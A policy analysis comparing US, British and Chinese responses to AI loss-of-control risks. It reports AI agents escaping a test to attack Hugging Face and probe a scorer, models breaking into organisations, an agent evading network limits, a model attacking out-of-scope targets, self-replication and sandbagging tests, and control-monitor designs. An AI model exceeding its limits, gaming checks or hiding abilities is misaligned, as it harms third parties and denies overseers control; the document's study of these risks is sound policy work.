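The test is rough because the administration had begun to worry about AI before the accidents became public. In May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models. The trigger was Anthropic's Mythos, whose hacking skills OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched. But people mostly worry about what a hacker could do with Mythos, which fits the older view of AI risk as a matter of rivals and spies. It would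 be a real change if officials discussed American systems that make mistakes or do things nobody asked for.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military warning that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to intercept the ship. CNN made this public on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

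Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* retells CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then had AI write up this conclusion in the usual format for intelligence, and military officials received that version. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the intelligence and discovered where it had come from.

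The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Most officers would be somewhat suspicious of a chatbot's answer, but a report in the usual format looks as if a trained analyst wrote and checked it.

The story rests on unnamed sources. Four people told CNN that the military had moved to intercept the ship, two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said that aircraft were already in the air. Only one called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Neither the Pentagon nor the command's Pacific branch, where the original intelligence came from, responded to CNN's request for comment, so officials have confirmed none of the story. The claim that the military moved to intercept the ship is still fairly credible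 because four sources support it. The claim that the report almost started a war is more speculative, since China might have responded to a boarding with only a furious protest.

Even the date has been misreported. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, relaying an analysis from the American magazine The National Interest, places the incident on 26 September, eight days after CNN reported it.

This was an ordinary, self-inflicted failure in which someone believed a chatbot's wrong answer. China did nothing to cause it. The chatbot did not resist anyone and would presumably have stopped if the analyst had closed the window. People were involved throughout, from the analyst who asked the question to the officers who planned the boarding, but no one checked the answer until the last moment. One of CNN's sources said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties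 or attacks on friendly forces. Another said that errors of this type had happened before in the intelligence agencies.

In 2024 Biden banned circulating intelligence based entirely on AI output without a warning to readers, and that ban was probably still in force. The analyst may have broken it, or may have reasoned that a report built on a real manifest was not based "entirely" on AI. Intelligence experts told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different orders, with no common standard for checking the tools' output, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*.

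Only insiders knew about the ship between the spring and September, so the government's actions in those months give some idea of how much the near miss worried it. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. A month later, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) praised the agreements as a "historic step". In June Trump replaced Biden's memorandum on AI, which had set the rule about warning readers. The officials who drafted the replacement may never have heard of the ship, but that would also be worrying.

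### Agents outside their test

The second accident was an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others to download, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking skills, and moved to contain them, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage.

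METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published an independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR's investigators thought the agents were trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. The case resembles the earlier one in which OpenAI's o1-preview left its isolated test environment to finish a task, but this time hundreds of agents worked together and another company was harmed.

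Anthropic, like OpenAI, had accidents. It disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported, and it disclosed a fourth incident in September.

In late September OpenAI paused training of its latest models. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. The Press Trust of India, drawing on OpenAI's own report, instead linked it to an agent in training that had got round limits on its internet access on 20 September. Both could have contributed. Probing a website is less serious than breaking into it, but the intelligence agencies would probably have called it reconnaissance if Chinese AI agents had done the same.

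The agents plainly acted against the will of the people responsible for them, so whether any of this was loss of control depends on the second half of the definition. OpenAI could apparently contain the agents once it knew what they were doing, but it didn't work out that its own agents were involved until a week after the attack ended, and nobody can correct a system without knowing that it has gone wrong. I would call this a brief and recoverable loss of control. On the Institute for Security and Technology's scale from 0 to 5, it looks like level 2, isolated incidents in live use, although the agents were officially still in a test.

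The public knows far more about the agents than about the ship. OpenAI published a technical report and let outsiders investigate, and Anthropic disclosed its own failures. The Pentagon has published nothing about a near miss that involved its own staff and aircraft and a nuclear-armed rival. Military secrecy explains much of this, since a detailed account might reveal how the United States intercepts signals. But secrecy does not obviously explain why officials could not confirm that an error had happened or announce a new rule for analysts.

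In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, published in The Intercept, Biddle (2026) argues that politicians and journalists were so absorbed by the idea of malicious machines that few of them questioned the Department of Defense. He exaggerates when he writes that the incident could have led to human extinction, because that would have taken a boarding, then a battle, then a nuclear exchange. He also finds warnings about rogue AI vague. But he is right that the ship got less attention than it deserved, and the government's response supports this.

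### The accord

That response began on 29 September, when six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They were Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump has called it "morally binding". According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

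The accord had no timetable until officials and the companies agreed on one at a meeting on 3 December. Each company was to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027, it was to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and an independent committee of its board was to have met to review whether the company was keeping its promises.

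According to the White House statement, quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the controls are to "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas" and ensure that models do not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This describes what happened at Hugging Face. It also clearly uses "alignment" in the technical sense, whereas the word's meaning in Hegseth's January memo is uncertain. Gabbard had told senators in March that machines might act against Americans, but she gave no example and proposed no remedy. The White House named the failure and gave a date for the remedy.

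The weak point is the phrase "critical areas", which the two sides had still not fully defined nine weeks after the signing, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Semafor. If the phrase ends up covering only power grids and biological weapons, an agent that breaks into a software company might fall outside it. The companies are also supposed to hire auditors a month before the standards are due. Auditors can help write the standards, but they would then be assessing their own work.

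The accord covers companies, so it would not have affected the analyst's report on the ship, which was a failure in how the government used a model, not in how a company trained one. It also does not cover every company that supplies the armed forces. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* reports that Microsoft and Amazon agreed in May to offer AI to the Pentagon, but neither is among the six signatories.

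### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force, on 4 October. In the post quoted in AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), he gave it the job of coordinating the government so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". He said it would also protect the interests and improve the lives of all Americans, but he did not mention the accidents.

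Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force with three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the members include Vice President Vance and Defence Secretary Hegseth, with David Sacks, Trump's former White House AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, taking part from outside. Clayton was a Wall Street lawyer and chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, in Trump's first term. AFP notes that he has no background in the technology industry.

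The force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, as Gold (2026) first reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. That started a 120-day period to advise the president, so the report should arrive around 12 February 2027. According to Hindustan Times, it will cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the consequences of excessive regulation. The charter also proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their safeguards.

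The force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". They also commissioned a three-part study from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The third part is probably the first official assessment of anything close to loss of control that the Trump administration has asked for, apart from the Pentagon committee that Congress forced on it. Those at the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

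Michael will build the system through which companies report problems, which could discourage them from reporting promptly. He defended the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk because of limits the company had placed on its own model. A company that finds worrying behavior in a model it sells to the armed forces will have to report it to him, and may wait until it has fixed the fault, or at least until it is very sure of it. Aviation regulators partly solved a similar problem with pilots by having reports of mistakes sent to NASA, which has no power to punish them.

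Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, were to run the working group on the accord. Trump has since replaced the White House's cyber director after a series of technology outages (WGCU, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). The group has therefore presumably lost one of its two leaders.

### What Clayton considers the risk

Clayton's public remarks are mostly about other countries. When he took the job, three months after the attack on Hugging Face, he told The Wall Street Journal that there was a great risk of the United States not being first, according to To Thema Online's Greek report, *Ο Τραμπ διόρισε τον Τζέι Κλέιτον «τσάρο» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης στις ΗΠΑ*. Officials also told the Journal that the task force would leave most AI risk management to the industry.

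On 16 October, the day after the first meeting, he gave a television interview that Frudd reports at some length in The Epoch Times. Asked about foreign espionage, he said that companies and the government both "need to be wary of" it. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea all had significant technical ability, he said, and "We need to stay ahead of them." He tied AI's dangers mainly to cyberattacks and said that the government was working on "hardening" the systems that run water, electricity and defence. Frudd's account of the interview does not mention loss of control, although the force had commissioned a study of "model control" the day before.

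Clayton cited a recent case in which prosecutors accused an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, of hiding a recording device in one of the company's offices. He said the affair "underscores why winning the global super intelligence race is a national security prerogative". The allegation is serious if true, but the obvious remedy is better security. If spies can record OpenAI's meetings, a faster American programme will mostly give them more secrets to steal.

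Some of his proposals would still reduce the risk from American systems. A water company that secures its network against Iranian hackers also makes it harder to breach for an AI agent that gets out of a test in San Francisco. The intelligence agencies' warnings about foreign cyberattacks may therefore lead to some protection against self-inflicted harm, even if no one discusses that risk.

Officials around him have gone a little further. In a 12 October interview described in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor acknowledged concerns about controlling increasingly capable systems and said safeguards would evolve with the technology. He added that companies that believe they are releasing products they cannot control should take their existing legal responsibilities seriously. Trump, who has pressed hardest for the new name, was blunter on 20 November: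 "Problem is, it may be too super."

### The case for a light touch

The administration's main argument, made by Trump, is that tighter rules would slow American companies and give Chinese ones an advantage. Kupor said there was "no magical kill switch", because slowing down at home would not stop adversaries from advancing. His argument about responsibility was better. He said the companies know their models best and are already liable for harm under existing law, and that the government would not simply "wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work". Outside auditors would report to the board, and officials could check the results. The administration also worries that large companies would write the rules to suit themselves and shut out smaller ones.

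These arguments are reasonable, but the one about China has little bearing on the accidents. A leading American laboratory, OpenAI, built the agents, and a longer lead over China would not have kept them in their test. Kupor's point is a good reason to oppose a general slowdown, but a much weaker reason to oppose a law requiring companies to report an agent's escape within days, because such a law would slow them very little.

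Clayton expects the rules to grow out of dialogue, and points to how the SEC and the Federal Reserve manage risk. The comparison is a good one, but it weakens the case for a purely voluntary scheme. American law requires companies listed on the stock exchange to have internal controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Congress tightened those requirements in 2002 because boards and auditors, left to themselves, had failed to catch accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The SEC can also fine a company or take it to court, and Clayton did both as its chairman. Under the accord, the only penalty for a company that misses its January deadline is embarrassment.

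Critics in Congress make roughly this point. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told CNN that the initiative lacked a lasting strategy backed by congressional authority, Hindustan Times reported. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce real protections or only good publicity. Other members had already proposed stronger measures, including a House bill to require an emergency off-switch for AI systems. An off-switch would have been of limited use in July, though, because OpenAI did not immediately realise that it needed one.

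Some of the administration's supporters also see the difficulty. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) describes Clayton's task as keeping America ahead while working out "if and how the growing technology can be contained". RedState is a conservative site that shares Trump's dislike of regulation, and a year earlier its writers would have been less likely to ask whether AI could be contained.

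### Guardrails with China

After Trump and Xi met in September, the United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and regular talks that the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The first exchange was due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Trump announced afterwards that they would agree on "joint guardrails". He gave no details of what these would be or when they would appear, according to an NPR report carried by WGCU.

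The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes beyond the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported Xi as saying that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi's wording is broader than Bessent's because it can also cover an agent that escapes from a laboratory.

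Bessent's rule is worth having, but the operation against the Chinese ship would have satisfied it. A human analyst wrote the question, human officers gave the orders, and humans were preparing to board. A rule that would have prevented the near miss would need to cover how people check a machine's output before acting on it, which is much harder to put in a communiqué. It also matters who decides which operations are "major", since stopping a single cargo ship might not count.

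In an analysis relayed by Al Bayan, researchers suggest that Washington and Beijing could agree on definitions of terms such as "loss of control" and "AI-enabled attack", list the incidents that require immediate notice, and include military officers and engineers as well as diplomats in the communication channel. They think that fear of losing control may create an opportunity for cooperation, but that a crisis can also cause panic and hasty retaliation. The spring incident shows how hard notification would be. Had the channel existed then, American officers would have had to tell Beijing that they had nearly boarded one of its ships because of a chatbot.

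Neither government has let the talks slow its competition with the other. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers can rent. Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead.

### Four steps after the accidents

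The official account has changed most at the first step, naming the risk. In March the intelligence agencies offered two vague sentences about control. By December the White House had a written commitment that companies should keep models from entering systems in unexpected ways, and the president's science advisers had "model control" on their list. That counts as naming a self-inflicted risk, at least for agents in private laboratories. In the other accident, no official has publicly acknowledged that an AI tool misled the armed forces about the ship.

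At the second step, assessment, the work has started but not finished. Clayton now has an unusual amount of it due at once, along with the companies and the Pentagon:

| Date | What is due | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Safety teams formed and outside auditors hired | The six companies |
| 31 January 2027 | Control standards in place, board committees meet | The six companies |
| 31 January 2027 | Report on advanced AI, including whether humans can override it | The Pentagon's steering committee |
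| 1 February 2027 | Annual threat assessment | Clayton, as intelligence director |
| About 12 February 2027 | Report on AI's risks and opportunities | Clayton, as head of the task force |

The dates may slip, as the last threat assessment came out six weeks late. But Clayton is due to sign two documents on threats to the United States within about two weeks, and it would be odd if one discussed American AI agents escaping their tests and the other covered only China. He could use the companies' reports in the threat assessment, since Michael's system should get them to the government without spying on Americans.

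Before October no one in the administration was responsible for the behaviour of private AI systems, and now Clayton is. But each of the four leaders already has a demanding job, and Trump's announcement included no budget or staff. Someone will also have to decide who takes over after the task force's deadline. Clayton's other office is the natural one to handle errors in AI-assisted intelligence, since it oversees the agencies and could issue a single standard for checking what chatbots produce, but no account of his plans mentions one.

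Nothing yet binds the government, since the accord is voluntary and applies to companies, and the agreement with Xi has no published text. The firmest limits of the year came from the developers. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August, according to Axios, and more of it in September, at some loss to itself and without an order from Washington. Over the same months the Pentagon kept expanding its use of AI. Hegseth had said that the armed forces were using "every tool of AI" in the war against Iran, according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. There is no public sign that the report on the ship made him withdraw any of those tools.

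## Britain and China compared

Britain relies mostly on American AI models and tests them closely. China builds its own and is the rival American officials have in mind when they talk about winning in AI.

Britain has to count American AI systems among its own when it weighs risk. If an American model in a British ministry ignores its operators, the harm is self-inflicted because Britain chose to use the model, even if no British engineer could correct it. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company.

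### A new name for the AI Safety Institute

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during an international summit at Bletchley Park, to test the most advanced AI models. Its original brief ranged from social harms such as bias to the extreme case of humanity losing control of AI completely. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference.

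The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, promised a new criminal misuse team, shared with the Home Office, and a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the change a significant departure from the original mandate.

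The government listed the risks as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse images. All of these involve a person misusing a system that follows instructions. The list left out loss of control, which had been in the 2023 brief.

The risk of AI itself causing harm reappeared ten days later in a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). In it, Kyle cited the first edition of Bengio's survey and told members that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and that the country must not ignore them. So the government still recognised this danger but left it out of the press version, presumably because fraud is easier to explain.

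The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* interprets the partnership with the defence laboratory as a move towards military use of advanced AI. That goes further than the government's description of the partnership as a way to assess risks. But a body that works closely with a defence ministry may find it harder to criticise that ministry's systems.

### What the institute tests

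The institute has kept two teams that work on loss of control, according to the House of Lords Library, which briefs peers before debates. The control team assumes a model may be untrustworthy and designs ways to use it anyway. For example, if a model writes software for a power company, a second model could check every change and flag suspicious ones, such as one that would switch off the activity log, for an engineer to inspect. The alignment team funds research on training models to do what people intend, preferably with methods that need little supervision.

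The institute also tests whether models could copy themselves to other computers without permission. Its RepliBench tests, from April 2025, divide the job into steps such as getting computing power, copying the model's weights out of a developer's systems and keeping the copy running. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 says that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

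This is a steep rise, but a model that passes separate tests may still be unable to escape. If it had a 60% chance of success at each of five steps, and failures were independent, it would complete all five about 8% of the time. The tests are also simplified, and nobody is trying to catch the model.

The institute's researchers found that models could hide their abilities in tests when told to, but had not caught one doing so unprompted. The Lords Library quotes them as concluding that "some of the capabilities" a model would need to evade human control were improving.

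A result from September 2026 deals more directly with actions that nobody requested. The institute ran an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulated network, with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model attacked targets outside its task by tampering with software those targets relied on, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. The results show that a more capable model can be much more likely to exceed its instructions, but they do not estimate how often such attacks would happen in normal use, because ordinary customers would not get the model without its safeguards.

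The institute depends on companies to give it access to their models. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a minister told the Lords the institute was one of a handful of organisations to have had Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release. Britain has no law compelling this access. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but the government's AI update of September 2026 still listed no such bill. The institute can therefore tell a company that its model is dangerous, but it cannot stop the release.

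### McCallum's two speeches

Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, devoted most of his annual threat speech on 16 October 2025 to terrorists and hostile states (Hull & Humber Chamber, *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*, 2025). He said MI5 and the police had stopped 19 late-stage attack plots since the start of 2020, and that in one year MI5 had tracked more than twenty potentially lethal plots backed by Iran.

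Near the end he turned to AI, starting with its use by terrorists and foreign states. He then said MI5 also had to think about "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". He said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios" and that AI might never "mean" harm, but that ignoring its potential to cause harm would be reckless.

McCallum said this five months before Gabbard told the US Senate that machines might act against Americans, and he was clearer than she was. He distinguished autonomous systems from people who misuse AI, so he could not have meant only Chinese hackers. Like Gabbard, he did not say how likely the threat was, and the only timeframe he gave was "the years ahead".

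He also described MI5's own AI, which searches images for guns and messages for phrases that might reveal an assassination plot. A tool like this can miss an important phrase or point officers towards an innocent family. He did not discuss such errors, saying only that MI5 uses AI "ethically and responsibly", though he spent several sentences on the more distant danger.

Lord Fairfax, a Conservative peer, soon quoted the warning in a question about keeping advanced AI controllable, which the Lords debated on 8 January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Replying for the government, Lord Leong said McCallum's remarks showed that advanced AI had become relevant to national security, the economy and public safety (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). Three weeks later, in a Lords debate on superintelligence, one speaker quoted the institute's worst case, a "catastrophic, irreversible loss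 of control", and was particularly worried about military systems (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*).

Ministers were more careful. In December 2025 Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, had said that loss of control "is taken seriously by many experts and warrants close attention". He supported paying attention to the risk but attributed the concern about it to experts.

McCallum went further in his next speech, on 13 October 2026, after the summer's accidents. LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* reports that he distinguished misuse by human adversaries from "the potential risks posed by AI itself" and used the researchers' term, the alignment problem. He said that people had no experience of facing an actor smarter than themselves. Among the ways people might misuse AI, he gave the most weight to biological weapons, but he did not rank that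 risk against the alignment problem.

He also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5. It will draw on the National Cyber Security Centre, the National Crime Agency and specialists at the AI Security Institute, and McCallum wants it to "separate the bluster from the realities", according to *MI5 opens an AI threat centre as OpenAI tells MPs more* (Constantin, 2026). The government will decide how to respond, according to the Egyptian news site Elbalad, citing Politico.

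MI5 already has two centres of this kind, one for terrorism and one for hostile states. The terrorism centre sets a public threat level, which rose in April to "severe", meaning an attack within six months is highly likely (NDTV's *Iran, Russia, AI, Terrorists*). Nobody has promised that the new centre will publish a similar judgement about AI systems escaping their operators, but if it did, Britain would have the kind of assessment that American intelligence has not published.

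McCallum wants the centre to give ministers "a single version of the truth", so that departments do not offer competing views. A single version is convenient for ministers but awkward when experts disagree so widely about the danger. American agencies published their disagreement over the origin of COVID-19, which let readers see how weak the evidence was. The centre will also need the companies' cooperation. On the day of the speech OpenAI told a committee of MPs that more incidents with its agents might come to light.

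### Defence and security strategies

Britain's main strategy documents contain little like McCallum's warning. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, which three outside experts led for the government, recommends a rapid shift towards autonomy and AI in the conventional forces. Its best-known digital proposal is a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors, commanders and weapons by 2027. The web is meant to make strikes faster. For example, a drone that spots a vehicle would pass the target to whichever unit could hit it soonest.

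The National Security Strategy, which followed three weeks later, differs mainly in scale, as it covers AI for the whole country rather than for the armed forces. It treats AI largely as a technology in which Britain needs strength of its own, and focuses much more on hostile states and dependence on others. Neither document has a section on losing control of Britain's own AI systems. Government spending reflects the same priorities. The minister who praised the institute's early access in June also announced £1.6 billion for British AI companies and hardware.

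Anne Keast-Butler, the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, called AI an "unstoppable force" in a lecture in May 2026 and announced the blueprint for an AI-powered national cyber defence tool, according to The Independent's *AI is ‘unstoppable force’ that the UK must harness for good* (2026). ITPro's *UK wants an AI-powered anti-hacking system* reports that she was concerned that others were weaponising algorithms and that China was now a "tech superpower". A tool that defends a whole country's networks would need wide access to them, so its faults would matter a great deal.

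Britain's precautions for its own military AI are mostly in less prominent papers. The defence ministry's 2022 policy rules out weapons that choose and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". A 2024 directive, *Dependable AI in Defence*, requires each part of the ministry to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI and to send the riskiest projects higher up for approval. These rules resemble the Pentagon's and share a weakness, which is that the ministry can rewrite them.

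### China's safety framework

The most explicit official text in this comparison is China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee under the country's internet regulator issued in September 2024. One of the ethical risks it lists is that AI may one day become uncontrollable. A system might acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from people.

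Apart from self-awareness, which nobody knows how to test, these are close to the warning signs that American and British researchers look for. The drafters attribute the danger to the technology, not to a foreign government, and their wording doesn't exempt Chinese models.

In September 2025, the committee strengthened the text in version 2.0. It added a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, which it said could threaten human survival. It recommended human oversight of important decisions and emergency mechanisms for stopping a system. It also proposed grading AI risks by the setting, the system's capability and its number of users.

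Rivals appear elsewhere in the framework, whose 2024 version counts foreign export restrictions on chips and software as a safety risk because they could cut off the supply chain. This classification is less strange in Chinese, where one word, *anquan*, means both safety and security, so Kyle's change from "Safety" to "Security" in the British institute's name would not show.

The word for "controllable" is similarly ambiguous. Chinese officials have long used it for technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers, and they also want to control what chatbots say. When Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable, he could have meant either of these or human control over AI systems. The framework is valuable because it describes a system that resists people, which is much less ambiguous.

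It is guidance, however, and there is no fine for ignoring it. China's binding rules of 2023 require security assessments for many public chatbots, but much of the testing concerns forbidden political content. The rules also exempt AI that is not offered to the public, so they would not apply to a model used inside a ministry. An amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, commits the state in general terms to stronger monitoring of AI risks.

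Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that fear of each other discourages the United States and China from regulating AI. China's cabinet listed a general AI law among its planned bills in 2023 and 2024 but dropped it in 2025, which supports his argument. However, China still regulates its public chatbots far more tightly than Washington does. Competition seems to have weakened interest in new limits more than it has weakened existing ones.

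China has no close equivalent of the British institute. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in February 2025, links existing universities and laboratories. Universities do some of the relevant testing. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that systems built on two open-weight models, one American and one Chinese, could start a separate working copy of themselves without help. The American one succeeded in five of ten trials and the Chinese one in nine. This task was much easier than escaping from a guarded company. The researchers published the results even though their own country's model copied itself more often.

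### State Security and army writers

The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, shows less interest in such dangers in public. It writes for ordinary citizens on the social network WeChat, usually to warn them about spies. In August 2025 it warned about people who deliberately put false material into AI training data, and cited research in which 0.01% of false text in the data raised a model's harmful output by 11.2%. In another post the ministry described an employee who used an open-source AI tool to process internal files on a computer that anyone could reach from the internet. Foreigners downloaded the files.

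In the second case, the employee was partly to blame for leaving the files exposed, but the harm in the ministry's account comes from the foreigners who accessed them. A model that misread the files, or sent them somewhere by itself, would not fit the kind of story the ministry usually tells.

Chinese military writers are franker about the risks of their own side's AI. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, draws on 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2017 to 2022. The writers doubted that the Chinese armed forces had the data, networks and testing to make military AI trustworthy, and some feared that it could misjudge a situation and make a crisis worse. The U.S.-China commission used similar doubts to estimate how fast China would adopt AI, but such doubts are also evidence that Chinese officers see unreliable AI as their own problem.

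The army's newspaper, the PLA Daily, has argued that AI should support commanders without replacing them. Chinese officers have a political reason to agree, because the armed forces answer to the Communist Party and a weapon that acts beyond its orders is outside the Party's control. But the Party's leaders have purged many senior generals, and they might come to trust machines more than generals.

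China's diplomatic position on autonomous weapons looks stricter than it is. In 2018 it told a UN meeting that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its definition covered only weapons that had five features together, including that nobody could stop them once started and that they could learn beyond what people expected. No sensible army would want such a weapon, so China could sign the ban and still build nearly everything that critics call autonomous. In 2021 it added, more usefully, that people must be able to suspend a weapon at any time.

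### The nuclear statement

On 16 November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time a Chinese leader had made this commitment with an American president. They also agreed that both countries should develop military AI prudently. They signed no treaty, and each government published its own account of the meeting.

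The Lima statement is one of the few cases in which China treated a failure of its own systems and of a rival's as a single problem. It is narrower than the 2022 commitment by Britain, France and the United States to keep human control of every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use, which also covers the information that leaders receive. The Lima statement covers only the decision, so Xi could still receive a missile warning generated by an AI system.

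This gap matters more for China than for Britain. Britain keeps its nuclear missiles on submarines that an enemy would struggle to find, so a prime minister has less reason to act within minutes. According to the Pentagon's reports on Chinese forces, China is moving towards a launch-on-warning posture, in which it would fire its missiles before an attacker's missiles land. A false alarm would then leave Xi very little time to ask where the warning came from.

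### What public texts can show

Both security services choose what to publish, for different reasons. McCallum has to justify MI5's budget to a parliament that can question him, and describing a new kind of threat helps him do that. He also plainly knew that sounding sensational could damage his reputation. The Ministry of State Security wants citizens to report spies, so its posts reveal little about what its analysts discuss among themselves.

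Chinese statements on human control also reach foreign readers. A country that is behind in computing power gains if its rival slows down, so Beijing could call for restraint without being worried. American officials sometimes suspect this. But that motive does not explain the 59 articles well, because admitting in a journal that China's army lacks reliable data does nothing to restrain the Pentagon. Such unflattering admissions are better evidence of Chinese concern than diplomatic principles are.

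By that standard, there is fair evidence that Chinese military specialists worry about AI errors, and weaker evidence that the security services worry about loss of control. A civilian standards committee wrote the framework. The evidence for Britain is stronger, since McCallum returned to the subject a year later and moved staff to it. Neither country has published anything that shows how likely its intelligence services think these risks are.

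### The two states on the four-step test

| Step | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|
| Names the risk | Yes, in both MI5 speeches | Yes, in both versions of the framework |
| Assesses it | Partly: the institute measures what models can do | Barely: grades for risks, but no published official estimate |
| Owner and money | The AI Security Institute and the new MI5 centre | The internet regulator and its standards committee, with no known budget for this |
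| Binds itself | Nuclear pledge and approval rules for military AI | Nuclear pledge |

Britain does best on the second step, though not because of its intelligence agencies. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, an assessment by the National Cyber Security Centre, judges that AI will "almost certainly" make intrusions more effective. The British government has published no similar judgement of how likely an AI system is to evade its operators, though the institute's test scores could support one.

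China's entry for the fourth step may be unfair, because its armed forces surely have internal rules on AI that outsiders cannot read. Britain publishes more of its rules, so it would look better even if the two countries' armed forces behaved identically.

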